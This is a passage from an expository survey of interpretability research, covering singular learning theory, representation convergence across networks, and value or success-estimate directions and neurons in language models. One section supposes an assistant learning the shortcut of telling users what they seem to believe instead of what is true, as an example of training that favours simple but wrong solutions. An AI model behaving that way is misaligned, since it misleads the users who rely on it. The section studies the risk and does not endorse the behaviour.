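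The larger difficulty is that developers train networks by gradient descent, not Bayesian inference. The formula describes probability over a whole space of weights as data accumulate, while gradient descent follows a single path from one starting point. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that training steps may act somewhat like additional examples. As evidence, they cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues (2025) on transformers that perform regression on examples in the prompt. During training, the transformers first approached a general solution with a lower estimated *λ*, then ended at a memorised solution with a higher one, the same order as A and B.

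Grokking happens in the opposite order, with the network relying mainly on memorization for thousands of passes before it switches to the general, trigonometric solution. Both solutions fit the training pairs, so if the trigonometric one has the lower *λ*, the network should favor it almost from the start. The formula may explain why the general solution is the better final state, but it doesn't explain the delay, which depends on the path training takes.

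The theory assumes very little about representation and does not require features, directions or circuits. *λ* can change when a network reorganises, even if nobody knows what the network has learned. But two different algorithms can have the same *λ*. To compare A with B, researchers must also say which weights belong to each, a definition that Furman found missing. In one attempt to recover the structure itself, researchers measured how each part of a model responds to small shifts in the data. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that, in a small model, the induction circuit appears as one of the main patterns in these responses. The researchers recognised it because they already knew which heads formed the circuit.

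### Simple solutions that are wrong

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, several of whom work at Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory to AI safety, use the theory to argue that training data affect a model's behaviour through its internal structure. Developers mostly shape that behaviour by choosing the data, or by using rewards and preferences that have a similar effect. The data determine the loss for every setting of the weights, the loss guides training, and training produces the internal structure that determines how the model behaves in new situations. Developers can specify the data and test the behaviour, but they understand little about how the data lead to the behaviour.

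Suppose B is the behaviour developers want and A is a shortcut. For example, an assistant might learn to tell users what they seem to believe instead of what is true, because the two usually agree in its training data. Honesty (B) has the lower loss, but at 10,000 examples the formula still favours A. Correct data may therefore not be enough, because the formula can favour a simpler solution until there are enough examples for its errors to outweigh its simplicity. Tests that resemble the training data won't reveal the problem, since A does nearly as well as B on them.

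The argument shows that such an outcome is possible, but not how common it is. The researchers do not measure *λ* for an honest model and a dishonest one, and nobody knows whether honesty is the more complex solution. They also discuss the objection that trial and error has worked well enough so far. They reply that early steam engines also came from tinkering, but running them safely at higher pressures required a theory of heat. The comparison is reasonable, though it doesn't establish that AI needs this particular theory.

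They do have evidence that data shape the order of learning. Small language models learn common word pairs first, then longer phrases, and later induction and how to match nested brackets. But they expect many learned programs to be collections of partial procedures and rules of thumb. If so, real training may not involve a clear choice between A and B.

### A mechanics of learning

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a programme modelled on physics, called "learning mechanics". It would predict aggregate quantities from the data, architecture and training rule, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. The paper treats singular learning theory as a different set of tools for the same goal.

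One of their examples is the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply the loss bends in the direction where it bends most. When a typical network trains on all its data at once, the curvature rises to about 2 divided by the learning rate and then stays near that value, which is called the edge of stability. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. On a simple bowl-shaped loss, a higher curvature would make each step overshoot the bottom by more than the last. In real networks, this overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions. The theory does not use any information about what the network represents.

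Another example shows a limit of this approach. Researchers trained a network of 200 neurons to copy the function of a network with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the three directions the smaller network used. When they multiplied the output by 30, the loss still fell, but the weights barely moved. A theory that predicts only the loss would miss this internal difference. Physicists and mathematicians call the first regime "rich" and the second "lazy". Van Rossem and Saxe's boundary between merging and memorising resembles this division and also depends on the scale of the weights.

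Simon and colleagues say feature learning requires, at a minimum, that a network's activations on a given input change during training. This criterion is precise but doesn't identify the features. They list a formal definition of features as an open problem, and hope a theory of training can show when concepts should form directions or when only a few should be active at once.

A theory of training might produce an account of representation, which makes it a serious alternative to settling representation first. The edge-of-stability result is an example of how much can be done without such an account. But a theory that predicts the loss and the curvature still wouldn't identify the trigonometric method as an algorithm, so it would be incomplete until it produced the missing definition.

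### Following concepts through training

Researchers can also choose a concept in advance and track where its examples lie in activation space. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) describes the region containing these examples as a "capsule" with a central direction, an angle around that direction that covers the examples, and a minimum and maximum length. Fitting a new capsule at each checkpoint shows whether training has rotated, narrowed or stretched the region.

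The researchers compared three kinds of training.

| Training | Main change |
| --- | --- |
| CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, from scratch | Central directions rotated at every layer tested. In the last, the capsules narrowed from about 67 to 44 degrees on average |
| Qwen2-VL, with rewards for answering questions about images | Central directions rotated by about 13 degrees in the last layer and very little elsewhere |
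| Qwen2.5-1.5B, with rewards for correct answers to maths problems | Most concepts barely changed. The capsule for minutes as a unit of time narrowed from about 73 to 66 degrees in the last layer tested |

This fits the idea that pretraining builds most of a model's internal structure and that later training makes smaller adjustments. But the maths training was short, at 750 steps on 500 problems, and raised accuracy only from 51.2 to 53.6 percent, so a longer run might have changed more.

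The capsules are a weaker measure than these angles suggest. On average, 94 percent of new examples of a concept fell inside its capsule, but non-examples often did too. In tests with equal numbers of examples and non-examples, only 50 to 55 percent of the items inside a visual concept's capsule belonged to the concept, little better than chance. For the maths concepts, the figure was 61 percent. The changes in the two image models may therefore reflect a general shift in the activations instead of a change in particular concepts. A single outlier can also set a capsule's width, and the minutes example is the most striking of 90 combinations of concept and layer.

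Tang and colleagues' method also requires that someone can name the concept and label its examples. For instance, it wouldn't detect a change in a model's success estimates during preference training unless researchers had first found a way to label the states involved. A capsule records only an outer boundary, so points arranged in a circle could have the same capsule as points scattered at random. Tang and colleagues' additional curves, which count how many examples lie at each angle and length, showed that images of stripes formed two groups inside one capsule, but not what the model used either group for.

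## Whether different networks form the same abstractions

The five modular addition networks that Nanda and colleagues trained all placed numbers on circles, but at different frequencies. A theory could have predicted the circles from the task and the training rule, but not the frequencies, which depended on the random starting weights. For language models too, a theory can derive the concepts from the data if the world determines which ones a network forms, but if chance or architecture determines them, researchers will have to examine each network separately.

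The answer also matters in practice. *Convergence of abstractions* points out that people state their values in terms of human concepts, so an AI would need concepts close to ours to act on those values. Researchers who interpret a network also have to translate its concepts into human ones. Even people share only some concepts, such as "cat" and "pain", and argue about where blue becomes green and what counts as freedom.

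### Information that matters at a distance

In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, the alignment researcher John Wentworth sets out the natural abstraction hypothesis. It has three parts: many kinds of mind converge on roughly the same abstractions, humans mostly use these abstractions too, and the abstractions consist of information that stays relevant at a distance.

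A water bottle contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room needs only six numbers to describe its position and orientation. The jiggling of each molecule has no predictable effect that far away. Wentworth's "telephone theorem" makes this precise for worlds where things interact directly only with their neighbours. Noise wipes out most information about a region as that information spreads, so only what passes from neighbour to neighbour almost perfectly intact still matters far away.

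Wentworth's everyday evidence is that babies learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. Far too many rules fit those examples for babies to learn the word from them alone, so babies must already have a short list of candidate concepts. That list could come from the structure of the world, as he suggests, but it could also come from human brains, and then a neural network might not share it.

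He accepts that a system could perform well without using natural abstractions. It could encrypt its inputs, work on what looks like noise, and decrypt the answer at the end. He expects training to favour natural abstractions because it favours solutions that survive small changes to the weights or the data, but he has not proved this. His theory also can't yet handle mathematical concepts such as groups, which is a problem here because the best-understood learned algorithm does modular addition.

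### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, replace distance with two conditions. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Suppose the observations come in two parts, *X*₁ and *X*₂. A latent Λ is natural if the parts are independent given Λ, and if either part alone is enough to recover it:

*P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) *P*(*X*₂ | Λ)

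*H*(Λ | *X*₁) ≈ 0 and *H*(Λ | *X*₂) ≈ 0

*H* is the uncertainty that remains about Λ, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.

One of their examples is a die of unknown bias, rolled 1,000 times. To simplify, suppose the die is either fair or loaded to land on six half the time. Let *X*₁ be the first 500 rolls and *X*₂ the rest. A fair die gives about 83 sixes in 500 rolls and a loaded one about 250, so either half is enough to identify the die. Once we know which die it is, the first half doesn't help us predict the second. "Fair or loaded" is therefore a natural latent. It would fail the second condition if each part were a single roll, because a six is only three times as likely with the loaded die as with the fair one.

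Suppose Alice's latent is whether the die is fair or loaded, while Bob makes the same predictions with a different latent that also makes the two halves independent. Bob's latent must determine whether the die is loaded. Otherwise, seeing the first half would change what Bob should expect from the second, and the halves would not be independent. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that Alice can be sure of recovering her latent from Bob's only if hers meets the second condition. This is because Bob could use the list of the first 500 rolls as his latent, or the list of the last 500, so Alice must be able to recover hers from either list alone.

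If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result. One example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, flipped in two batches of 1,000. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether heads or tails came up more often in the first. By the theorem, knowing any latent that makes the batches independent leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

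So if a network satisfies the assumptions, its internal state must contain the natural latents of its data, but the theorem doesn't specify their form. Alice's latent only has to be some function of Bob's, and that function could be as complicated as the maps Sutter and colleagues used to match any algorithm to any network. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited capacity to store natural latents as intermediate quantities, because no smaller variable makes the parts independent. Their argument covers what networks represent, but not whether they use directions, curves or something else to represent it.

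### Valued things and values

Wentworth hopes the hypothesis will make human values easier to specify. People care about things like trees, windows and clothes, and hardly ever about the state of a quantum field. If minds converge on concepts like "tree" and "window", an AI learning what people want has far fewer candidates to consider.

This claim is about the things people care about. The claim that human values themselves are natural abstractions is stronger. Two minds can share the concept "tree" while one wants to plant trees and the other wants to burn them. For the stronger claim to hold in Wentworth and Lorell's sense, separate samples of human life would have to point to the same values, as separate batches of rolls point to the same die. Wentworth doubts that people can even report what they like. A network that recovered human values in this way would have a value concept, which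 is different from a preference.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data converge on one shared representation of reality as they become more capable. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Photographs and captions are like those shadows, and a good enough model of either should recover the reality that produced them.

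They tested this on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. A vision model turned each image into a vector, and a language model did the same with each caption. For each image-caption pair, they listed the ten images closest to the image and the ten captions closest to the caption, then counted how many pairs appeared in both lists. Three shared pairs out of ten give a score of 0.3. The average over the whole set is the mutual nearest-neighbour score, and unrelated models would get about 0.01. Stronger language models scored higher against the vision model DINOv2, and this trend became the main evidence for the hypothesis.

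The scores were low. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA and got 0.135, which means the models had between one and two neighbours out of ten in common.

Models trained on the same kind of data form much more similar representations. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, so that a search engine can find similar texts. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) introduced vec2vec, which learns to translate one embedding model's vectors into another's without any examples of the same text embedded by both. This can work only if the two sets of vectors are arranged similarly.

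| Translation from Granite | Average cosine with the right vector | Right vector ranked first | Average rank of the right vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To GTR, vec2vec | 0.80 | 99% | 1.19 |
| To GTR, optimal transport | 0.70 | 0% | 2,774 |
| To GTE, vec2vec | 0.87 | 95% | 1.18 |
| To GTE, optimal transport | 0.85 | 0% | 2,680 |

Optimal transport, a standard way of matching two sets of points, came almost as close to the GTE vectors on average but was useless for finding the right text. Average similarity can be high even when the individual items don't match. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) does the same job with linear transformations. These results are strong evidence that text models agree with each other, but they don't test whether an image model would agree as well.

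### Re-testing the hypothesis

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can look more alike merely because they are larger. With a fixed number of inputs, wider networks score higher on several similarity measures even when their activations are unrelated. Depth has a similar effect because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs that could match by chance, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

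To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, found the best score again, and repeated this many times. They then set a threshold that only 5 percent of shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is the amount by which the real score exceeds this threshold, divided by the difference between 1 and the threshold. For a real score of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.5, the calibrated score is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models.

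| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with language ability, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | The similarities between all pairs of inputs, with most weight on the main directions of variation | 0.86, then 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | The gap that remains after rotating one set of points onto the other | 0.89, then 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which inputs are close to which | About 0.85 both times |

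Gröger and colleagues concluded that different networks converge on which inputs they represent close together, but that the evidence for a shared overall geometry was mostly an effect of network size.

Koepke and colleagues object that being nearest neighbours means little among 1,024 images, where a car's nearest neighbour may just be the only other car. In a larger collection, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption that names the same make. With 15 million items, the agreement score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but pairs of models for the same kind of data scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the study's larger collections. Agreement between vision and language stayed stable when the number of neighbours was set at 1 percent of the collection. So the models share broad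 categories but arrange the items within them differently.

Poor captions explain only part of the gap. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, longer captions narrowed it until they reached 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two models' distances between all pairs of inputs. By this measure, vision and language models scored only 51 to 58 percent as high with each other as vision models did with one another.

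The choice of captions affects how strongly a language model's agreement with vision models correlates with its ability. In Koepke and colleagues' re-test, recent language models no longer followed the original trend on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, measured ability with a test of general knowledge. They found that its correlation with agreement was 0.46 using the Wikipedia captions, 0.66 using detailed captions written by people, and 0.59 using the detailed captions cut to a tenth of their length. With good captions the nearest-neighbour score passed 0.3, compared with about 0.5 between models trained on the same kind of data. But these tests also used 1,024 items, so they don't refute Koepke and colleagues' finding about fine detail. Scores on a mathematics benchmark had no significant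 correlation with agreement, which suggests that sharing concepts with a vision model has little to do with being able to calculate.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) dispute that agreement is only local. They linked all the items in each model's space into a single network with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two models shared. This global score rose with model size and had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the nearest-neighbour score. When they also required the models to agree on distances, only 5.8 percent of the local score and 5.5 percent of the global one remained at one setting. That setting is severe, since a 1 percent difference in distance cuts a link's weight to 37 percent. A more informative result is that the rise with model size flattened as the requirement became stricter.

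### When identical features look different

Low scores are hard to interpret as well, because superposition can make networks with the same features look unrelated. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, consider two networks that each store *n* features in *m* dimensions, along random directions that they choose independently. For RSA and linear CKA, the expected score is about

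*m*/(*m* + *n*)

Two networks that represent exactly the same 1,000 features score 0.09 if they each have 100 dimensions and 0.33 if they each have 500. By the same reasoning, two 500-dimensional networks that share only half their features score about 0.17, so they look more alike than the 100-dimensional pair that shares all of them. Larger models may therefore score higher partly because they pack their features less tightly, even if they don't share more of them.

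Real networks probably don't form their directions independently. Liu and colleagues did not analyse nearest-neighbour scores, but they tested two vision models, DINO and CLIP, with sparse autoencoders. For most of the layers they compared, one model's dictionary entries predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. This fits the theory, but they trained the dictionaries jointly to share one code, which encourages agreement. Separately trained dictionaries can differ even on the same network.

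### Networks that respond alike

Language models can be expected to differ somewhat in the distances between their representations because of how they learn. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) cites theoretical work showing that next-token prediction fixes a representation only up to an invertible linear map, which can stretch some directions and shrink others. Two models could therefore make identical predictions but differ in which pairs of words are twice as far apart as others. Other training objectives leave less freedom. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies networks trained to predict their own representation of one view of the data from another. It proves that such networks learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their different kinds of data depict the same world and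 their training pairs connect the same states of that world. A text encoder of this kind with 109 million parameters agreed with vision models better than language models 660 times its size did.

Murphy and Brostow tested whether models also respond similarly to changes in their activations. They used the Jacobian lens, which finds the direction that most promotes each word in the output. Across 23 language models, the similarity in how these directions were arranged, measured by CKA, was 0.50 in the first layer and 0.78 in late ones. The models' final word vectors alone gave 0.64, so the layers in between add to the agreement. They also fitted a single rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. Steering vectors transferred between models with this rotation had 92 percent of the effect of those transferred with the best linear map.

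The rotation also worked between models trained on different kinds of data. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the vectors for "elephant" and "dog" in Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to a vision-language model's activations for a photograph of a dog. The model then answered "elephant". Training on paired images and text might explain that case, but vectors also transferred in both directions between language models and image classifiers that had never processed text. The models could produce the same outputs even if a rotation didn't align their activations, because a network can stretch its activations at one layer and undo the stretch at the next without changing any answer.

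This is better evidence than a similarity score, because the borrowed vector changes what the second model does. But it doesn't show that the models run the same algorithm. Their late layers can be similar just because they give the same answers, even if one model looks the answers up and the other calculates them. Similar activations in earlier layers can also feed different computations, as the two directions for "green" did in Anthropic's experiment. The Jacobian lens averages over many contexts, so it leaves out the steps a model takes on a particular question. A stricter test would copy an intermediate value from one model into another. If replacing the second model's vector for "spider" with the first model's vector for "ant" changed the second model's answer about legs from 8 to 6, the two models would share at least that step.

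## Estimates of success inside language models

A success estimate describes a language model's own progress, such as the chance that a half-written proof will succeed, whereas concepts like "spider" or "Tuesday" describe the subject of a text. Reinforcement learning defines such estimates exactly, so researchers can say what they are looking for before they examine a network.

### Values and surprises

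In reinforcement learning, an agent in a state *s* takes an action *a*, which leads to a new state and sometimes brings a reward. Its policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language model solving a maths problem, the state is the text so far, each action is a token, and the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The value function *V*(*s*) is the average reward an agent gets by continuing from state *s* under its current policy. If a model finishes the same half-written solution 100 times and is right 40 times, the value of that state is about 0.4. The action value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average reward if the agent first takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy. Both depend on the agent, so the same half-written solution has a higher value for a better mathematician.

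The temporal-difference error measures how much better or worse a step turned out than the agent's estimate implied:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

Here *r* is the reward for the step, *s*′ is the new state, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, a solution might go like this:

| Step | Value before | Value after | Reward | δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
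| Finds a useful substitution | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Makes a sign error | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Corrects it and gives the right answer | 0.2 | 0 (finished) | 1 | +0.8 |

The errors add up to 0.6, the difference between the final reward and the first estimate. An agent can also learn from them by adding a fraction of each error to the corresponding estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step would raise the estimate for the starting state from 0.4 to 0.43.

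Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often use a second large network to estimate *V*. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, replaced that network with a small probe on the activations of the model being trained. The probe predicts the expected reward, and the training program compares each answer's actual reward with that prediction. The activations therefore contain useful information about success. The training program uses this information, but the model itself may not.

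### Choices do not reveal values

One equation seems to offer a way to find values without looking inside a model. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, take it from a branch of reinforcement learning in which agents also earn a bonus for keeping their choices varied. For the best policy under that rule,

log π(*a*|*s*) = (*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*))/τ

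where the temperature τ sets the size of the bonus, and *Q* and *V* include it. Suppose a model chooses A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and τ is 1. Subtracting the equation for B from the equation for A gives

*Q*(A) − *Q*(B) = ln 0.8 − ln 0.2 = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The difference of 1.39 doesn't show that the model values A more than B, because the same calculation gives the same difference for a loaded coin that lands on A 80 percent of the time. For any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, we can pick any *V* and define *Q* as *V* + τ log π. The equation then holds exactly, whatever produced the choices.

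The choices don't determine the size of the gap either, since τ = 2 would double it. They also don't determine the level of the action values. Values of 0 and −1.39 produce the same choices as 100 and 98.61, because only the difference matters. A success estimate is supposed to provide that level, so we can't tell from a model's choice between A and B whether it treats its position as promising or hopeless. Xu and colleagues offer the equation only as a reason to look inside the model.

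The problem also affects attempts to infer a model's values from its moves. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (*The belief-action gap in language model agents*, 2026) studied OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B in a grid where it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They assumed that the probability of a move grows exponentially with the value of the state it leads to, which is the equation above in another form, and fitted the values to the model's moves. The fitted values predicted 45.2 percent of held-out moves, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four directions, but even values that predicted every move would only have summarised the moves.

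### Early evidence from learning within a prompt

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to find these quantities inside a language model. Llama 3 70B had to learn a game from its prompt. Its first choice, left or right, led to one of two states without any reward, and a second choice between left and right then brought a reward. To play well, the model had to learn how its first choice affected the later reward. Over 30 rounds it often found the best policy, while the 8B version played at about chance level. A standard learning rule that updates *Q* from temporal-difference errors described the larger model's choices better than a rule that considered only immediate rewards.

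The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the model's 80 layers and compared the autoencoders' entries with the errors that the learning rule would produce. The best match, an entry in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58 and so accounted for about a third of the variance. The entry's value jumped when the researchers changed the rewards partway through. When they set this entry to zero, the model played worse and less like the learning rule. Setting the least correlated entry in the same layer to zero didn't make the model play less like the rule.

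The best match among so many entries will look somewhat better than it is, though the intervention partly addresses this. The larger doubt is whether the entry measures success. In another task that Demircan and colleagues ran, Llama predicted the next step of a random walk through a network of named points. This task had no rewards, yet they again found entries that matched temporal-difference errors, this time about which points would come up later. A general signal of surprise about what comes next, which need not involve success, would explain both results.

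### A direction for being on the right track

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey also started from games in *The Value Axis* (June 2026), but tested the result on maths and code. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. At some point the player works out the rule, and from then on satisfies it on the first try.

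The researchers ran Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on these conversations and took the first paragraph after the discovery, which might be "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." They averaged the activations after the dash, where the player has satisfied the rule, and subtracted the average of those before it. They then averaged these differences over all the conversations to get the value axis. They computed one for every layer and mostly used the one from layer 21.

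On 25 new rules, the axis separated the tokens after the crucial word or mark from those before it with an AUROC above 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a random example of one kind gets a higher reading than a random example of the other, so guessing scores 0.5. The tokens after that word or mark always come later in the paragraph, which weakens the result, since a direction that tracks only position could pass the same test.

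The maths tests are more convincing. After Qwen had attempted 455 problems from the AIME, an American school competition, the researchers asked whether its answer was correct. The reading was higher on "yes" than on "no". It was higher on "no" when they asked whether the answer was incorrect, so the axis doesn't simply track agreement. The reading on the last ten tokens before the reply already separated confident from unconfident cases with a score above 0.75. It also fell just before the model backtracked with a word like "Wait".

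The results for code are harder to interpret. On 225 programming problems, correct solutions had higher average readings than versions with bugs, syntax errors or shuffled lines. They also had higher average readings than versions in which the researchers had only shortened the variable names to single letters. Those versions should still work, yet the axis separated them from the correct solutions more clearly than it separated the buggy versions from the correct solutions. The axis may partly measure how tidy or familiar the text looks.

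Steering provides evidence that the direction affects behaviour. When the researchers pushed activations towards high value, Qwen more often wrote that a partial solution would succeed, and it backtracked less. It also wrote shorter programs with fewer comments. Pushing towards low value had the opposite effects, including long, rambling comments about the reasoning. In a comparison across layers, the researchers used pushes of up to half the average length of the activations, which may be larger than any shift the model produces by itself.

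### What preference training changes

Jiang and colleagues next tested whether training could change these readings. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, to make 50 versions of Qwen, each favouring one word in a list, such as "accordion". Before training, the axis gave the favoured word the highest reading in 21 percent of trials, close to chance. Afterwards it did so in 36.2 percent, although nothing in the training referred to the axis. The training also affected unrelated work. When told to use the favoured word in variable names, these models wrote shorter code with fewer comments, much as if they had been steered towards high value.

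These models picked the favoured word about 88 percent of the time, so in most trials they must have chosen a word that didn't have the highest reading. Jiang and colleagues found a likely reason, which is that the change occurred mostly when the model itself wrote the word. In ten of the models, the share of trials in which the favoured word ranked highest rose from 24.1 to 35.9 percent in that case, but only from 19.3 to 20.2 percent when the word appeared in the user's list. Steering an option in the list towards high value didn't make the model pick it more often. The researchers concluded that the axis tracks the model's confidence in its own course, not how desirable an option is.

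They drew this contrast by testing a second direction, a "boundary" axis, which they built by comparing the paragraph after the player's first positive feedback with the one before it. After preference training, the boundary axis ranked the favoured word higher in both places, and steering an option along it made the model choose that option more often, up from 37.7 to 44.1 percent of the time. The boundary axis is a better candidate for part of a preference, while the value axis fits the definition of a success estimate.

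Later training also affects which situations get high readings. In real conversations, the assistant's highest readings came before requests to extract information in a fixed format, and its lowest before open-ended or politically sensitive questions, such as whether Taiwan is part of China. The base model did not show this pattern. The underlying direction may have existed before this training, but Jiang and colleagues did not test that.

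*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026) provides some evidence that language models contain an estimate of how well things are going relative to their goals. Han and colleagues rewarded and punished models in a maze designed to carry no emotional associations, and extracted a vector for each outcome. Steering with the punishment vector made models backtrack, express uncertainty and refuse requests in tasks unrelated to the maze. The reward vector pointed in almost exactly the opposite direction and had the opposite effects. The vectors also worked on models that had never trained on the maze, so reinforcement learning seems to have used a direction that already existed. Han and colleagues interpret this direction as the models' estimate of how well things are going, and make no claim about experience.

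### Value neurons and dopamine neurons

Xu and colleagues looked for success estimates in single coordinates of the residual stream, which they call neurons. They trained a probe, a small two-layer network, to predict the value of each state from one layer's activations by minimising the squared temporal-difference error at every token. Then they removed the inputs with the smallest weights, a few at a time. With less than 1 percent of the coordinates left, the probe was still about as good at predicting whether the model would answer correctly. They named the remaining coordinates value neurons.

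The probe's predictions from the question alone were modest, with an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two sets of problems. Question length alone scored 0.62, and for the smallest model it did better than the value neurons on both sets. Part of the probe's performance may therefore come from simple signs of difficulty. At the end of a finished answer, the probe's AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

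In the intervention experiments, the researchers used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that had learned maths by reinforcement learning. They set 1 percent of the coordinates in one layer (about 36 of 3,584) to zero. They repeated this in four early layers and tested the model on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems.

| Coordinates set to zero | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 75.2% |
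| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random coordinates | 74.6% |
| Coordinates from a probe for the next token | 76.4% |
| Coordinates with the largest weights | 71.6% |
| Coordinates chosen by Wanda, a standard pruning method | 65.8% |

In one of the four layers, accuracy fell to 1.2 percent. But some coordinates of a residual stream affect almost everything a model does. According to *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025), some dimensions in a model's last layer take extreme values on most inputs and help it predict common words. Deleting a coordinate with large values disturbs the stream far more than deleting a random one, whether or not the large coordinate carries information about success.

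Xu and colleagues acknowledge this possible confound and describe the interventions as preliminary. They also note that a probe trained on different answers might select different coordinates. They tested several known kinds of unusual coordinate in the second layer. Deleting the most damaging kind lowered accuracy to 65.8 percent, while deleting the value neurons lowered it to 37.0 percent. Large activations are therefore a less likely explanation, but still a possible one, because the two groups could overlap.

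The researchers' evidence that the neurons are specific to reward comes from comparing tasks. Deleting value neurons in the second layer reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 93.0 to 52.8 percent, but changed scores on two tests of factual recall by less than four points. This rules out a complete breakdown, but general damage could still produce the same pattern. A maths solution may run to hundreds of tokens, and a single error can make it wrong, while a factual answer takes only a few words.

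Losing a success estimate should make a model worse at judging when to persist and when to start again, which is what Jiang and colleagues measured. It shouldn't make the model lose its ability to multiply. A fall in accuracy from 75 to 20 percent suggests that the deleted coordinates do something more basic, perhaps in addition to carrying an estimate.

Xu and colleagues' second group of coordinates responds to changes in the estimate. They called these coordinates dopamine neurons because dopamine neurons in animals signal the difference between expected and actual reward, though they claim only that the two have similar functions. They divided each solution into paragraphs and had the model finish it many times from each break. The share of correct endings gave the value at that point, and the change in value from one break to the next gave the temporal-difference error. In their examples,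 coordinate 1,517 in the fifth layer rose when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake.

Averaged over all layers, the correlation between a probe's scores and the size of these changes was only 0.28, even among changes greater than 0.3. Using the best layer's probe to choose among four versions of each paragraph still raised accuracy, averaged over three models, to 72.3 percent, from 66.1 percent with a random pick.

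Value neurons seem to form before reinforcement learning. The top 1 percent of coordinates, 36 in each model, had an overlap of 0.283 between the original Qwen model and its retrained version (shared coordinates divided by all the coordinates in either set). That is about 16 shared coordinates, while chance would give fewer than one. A model trained on text may need estimates of success to predict what people write, since a writer who is stuck is more likely to continue with "wait" or "let's try something else".

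### When a model chooses the worse action

A model could estimate its prospects well and still choose badly. Luo, Pan and colleagues call this value-policy dissociation in *Represented but Not Used* (November 2026). They tested two Qwen models and GPT-OSS-20B in two settings. In Grid, the model crosses a 25-cell board to reach a goal. It sees only the neighbouring cells, but its prompt lists everything it has found so far. In WebShop, it searches a simulated online shop for a product that fits an instruction.

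The researchers based the value of each possible move in Grid on the length of the shortest remaining route to the goal on the known map, with shorter routes worth more. They then trained a linear probe to predict the values of all four moves from the activations at the end of the prompt. In WebShop, they estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue 40 times and averaging the final rewards. In this setting, the probe had to pick the better of two products. The table gives the share of decisions on which only the probe or only the model was right.

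| Model | Grid: only the probe | Grid: only the model | WebShop: only the probe | WebShop: only the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.3% | 1.8% | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 34.2% | 0.2% | 39.8% | 9.5% |

Some moves counted as wrong in Grid may not be mistakes. The researchers treat unexplored cells as free when assigning values, although according to the prompt, an unknown cell may or may not be free. A cautious model might take a longer route through cells it has already checked. But caution can't explain most of the failures. The smaller Qwen model reached the goal on only 12.6 percent of maps, and on 81 percent of them it went back and forth between the same moves.

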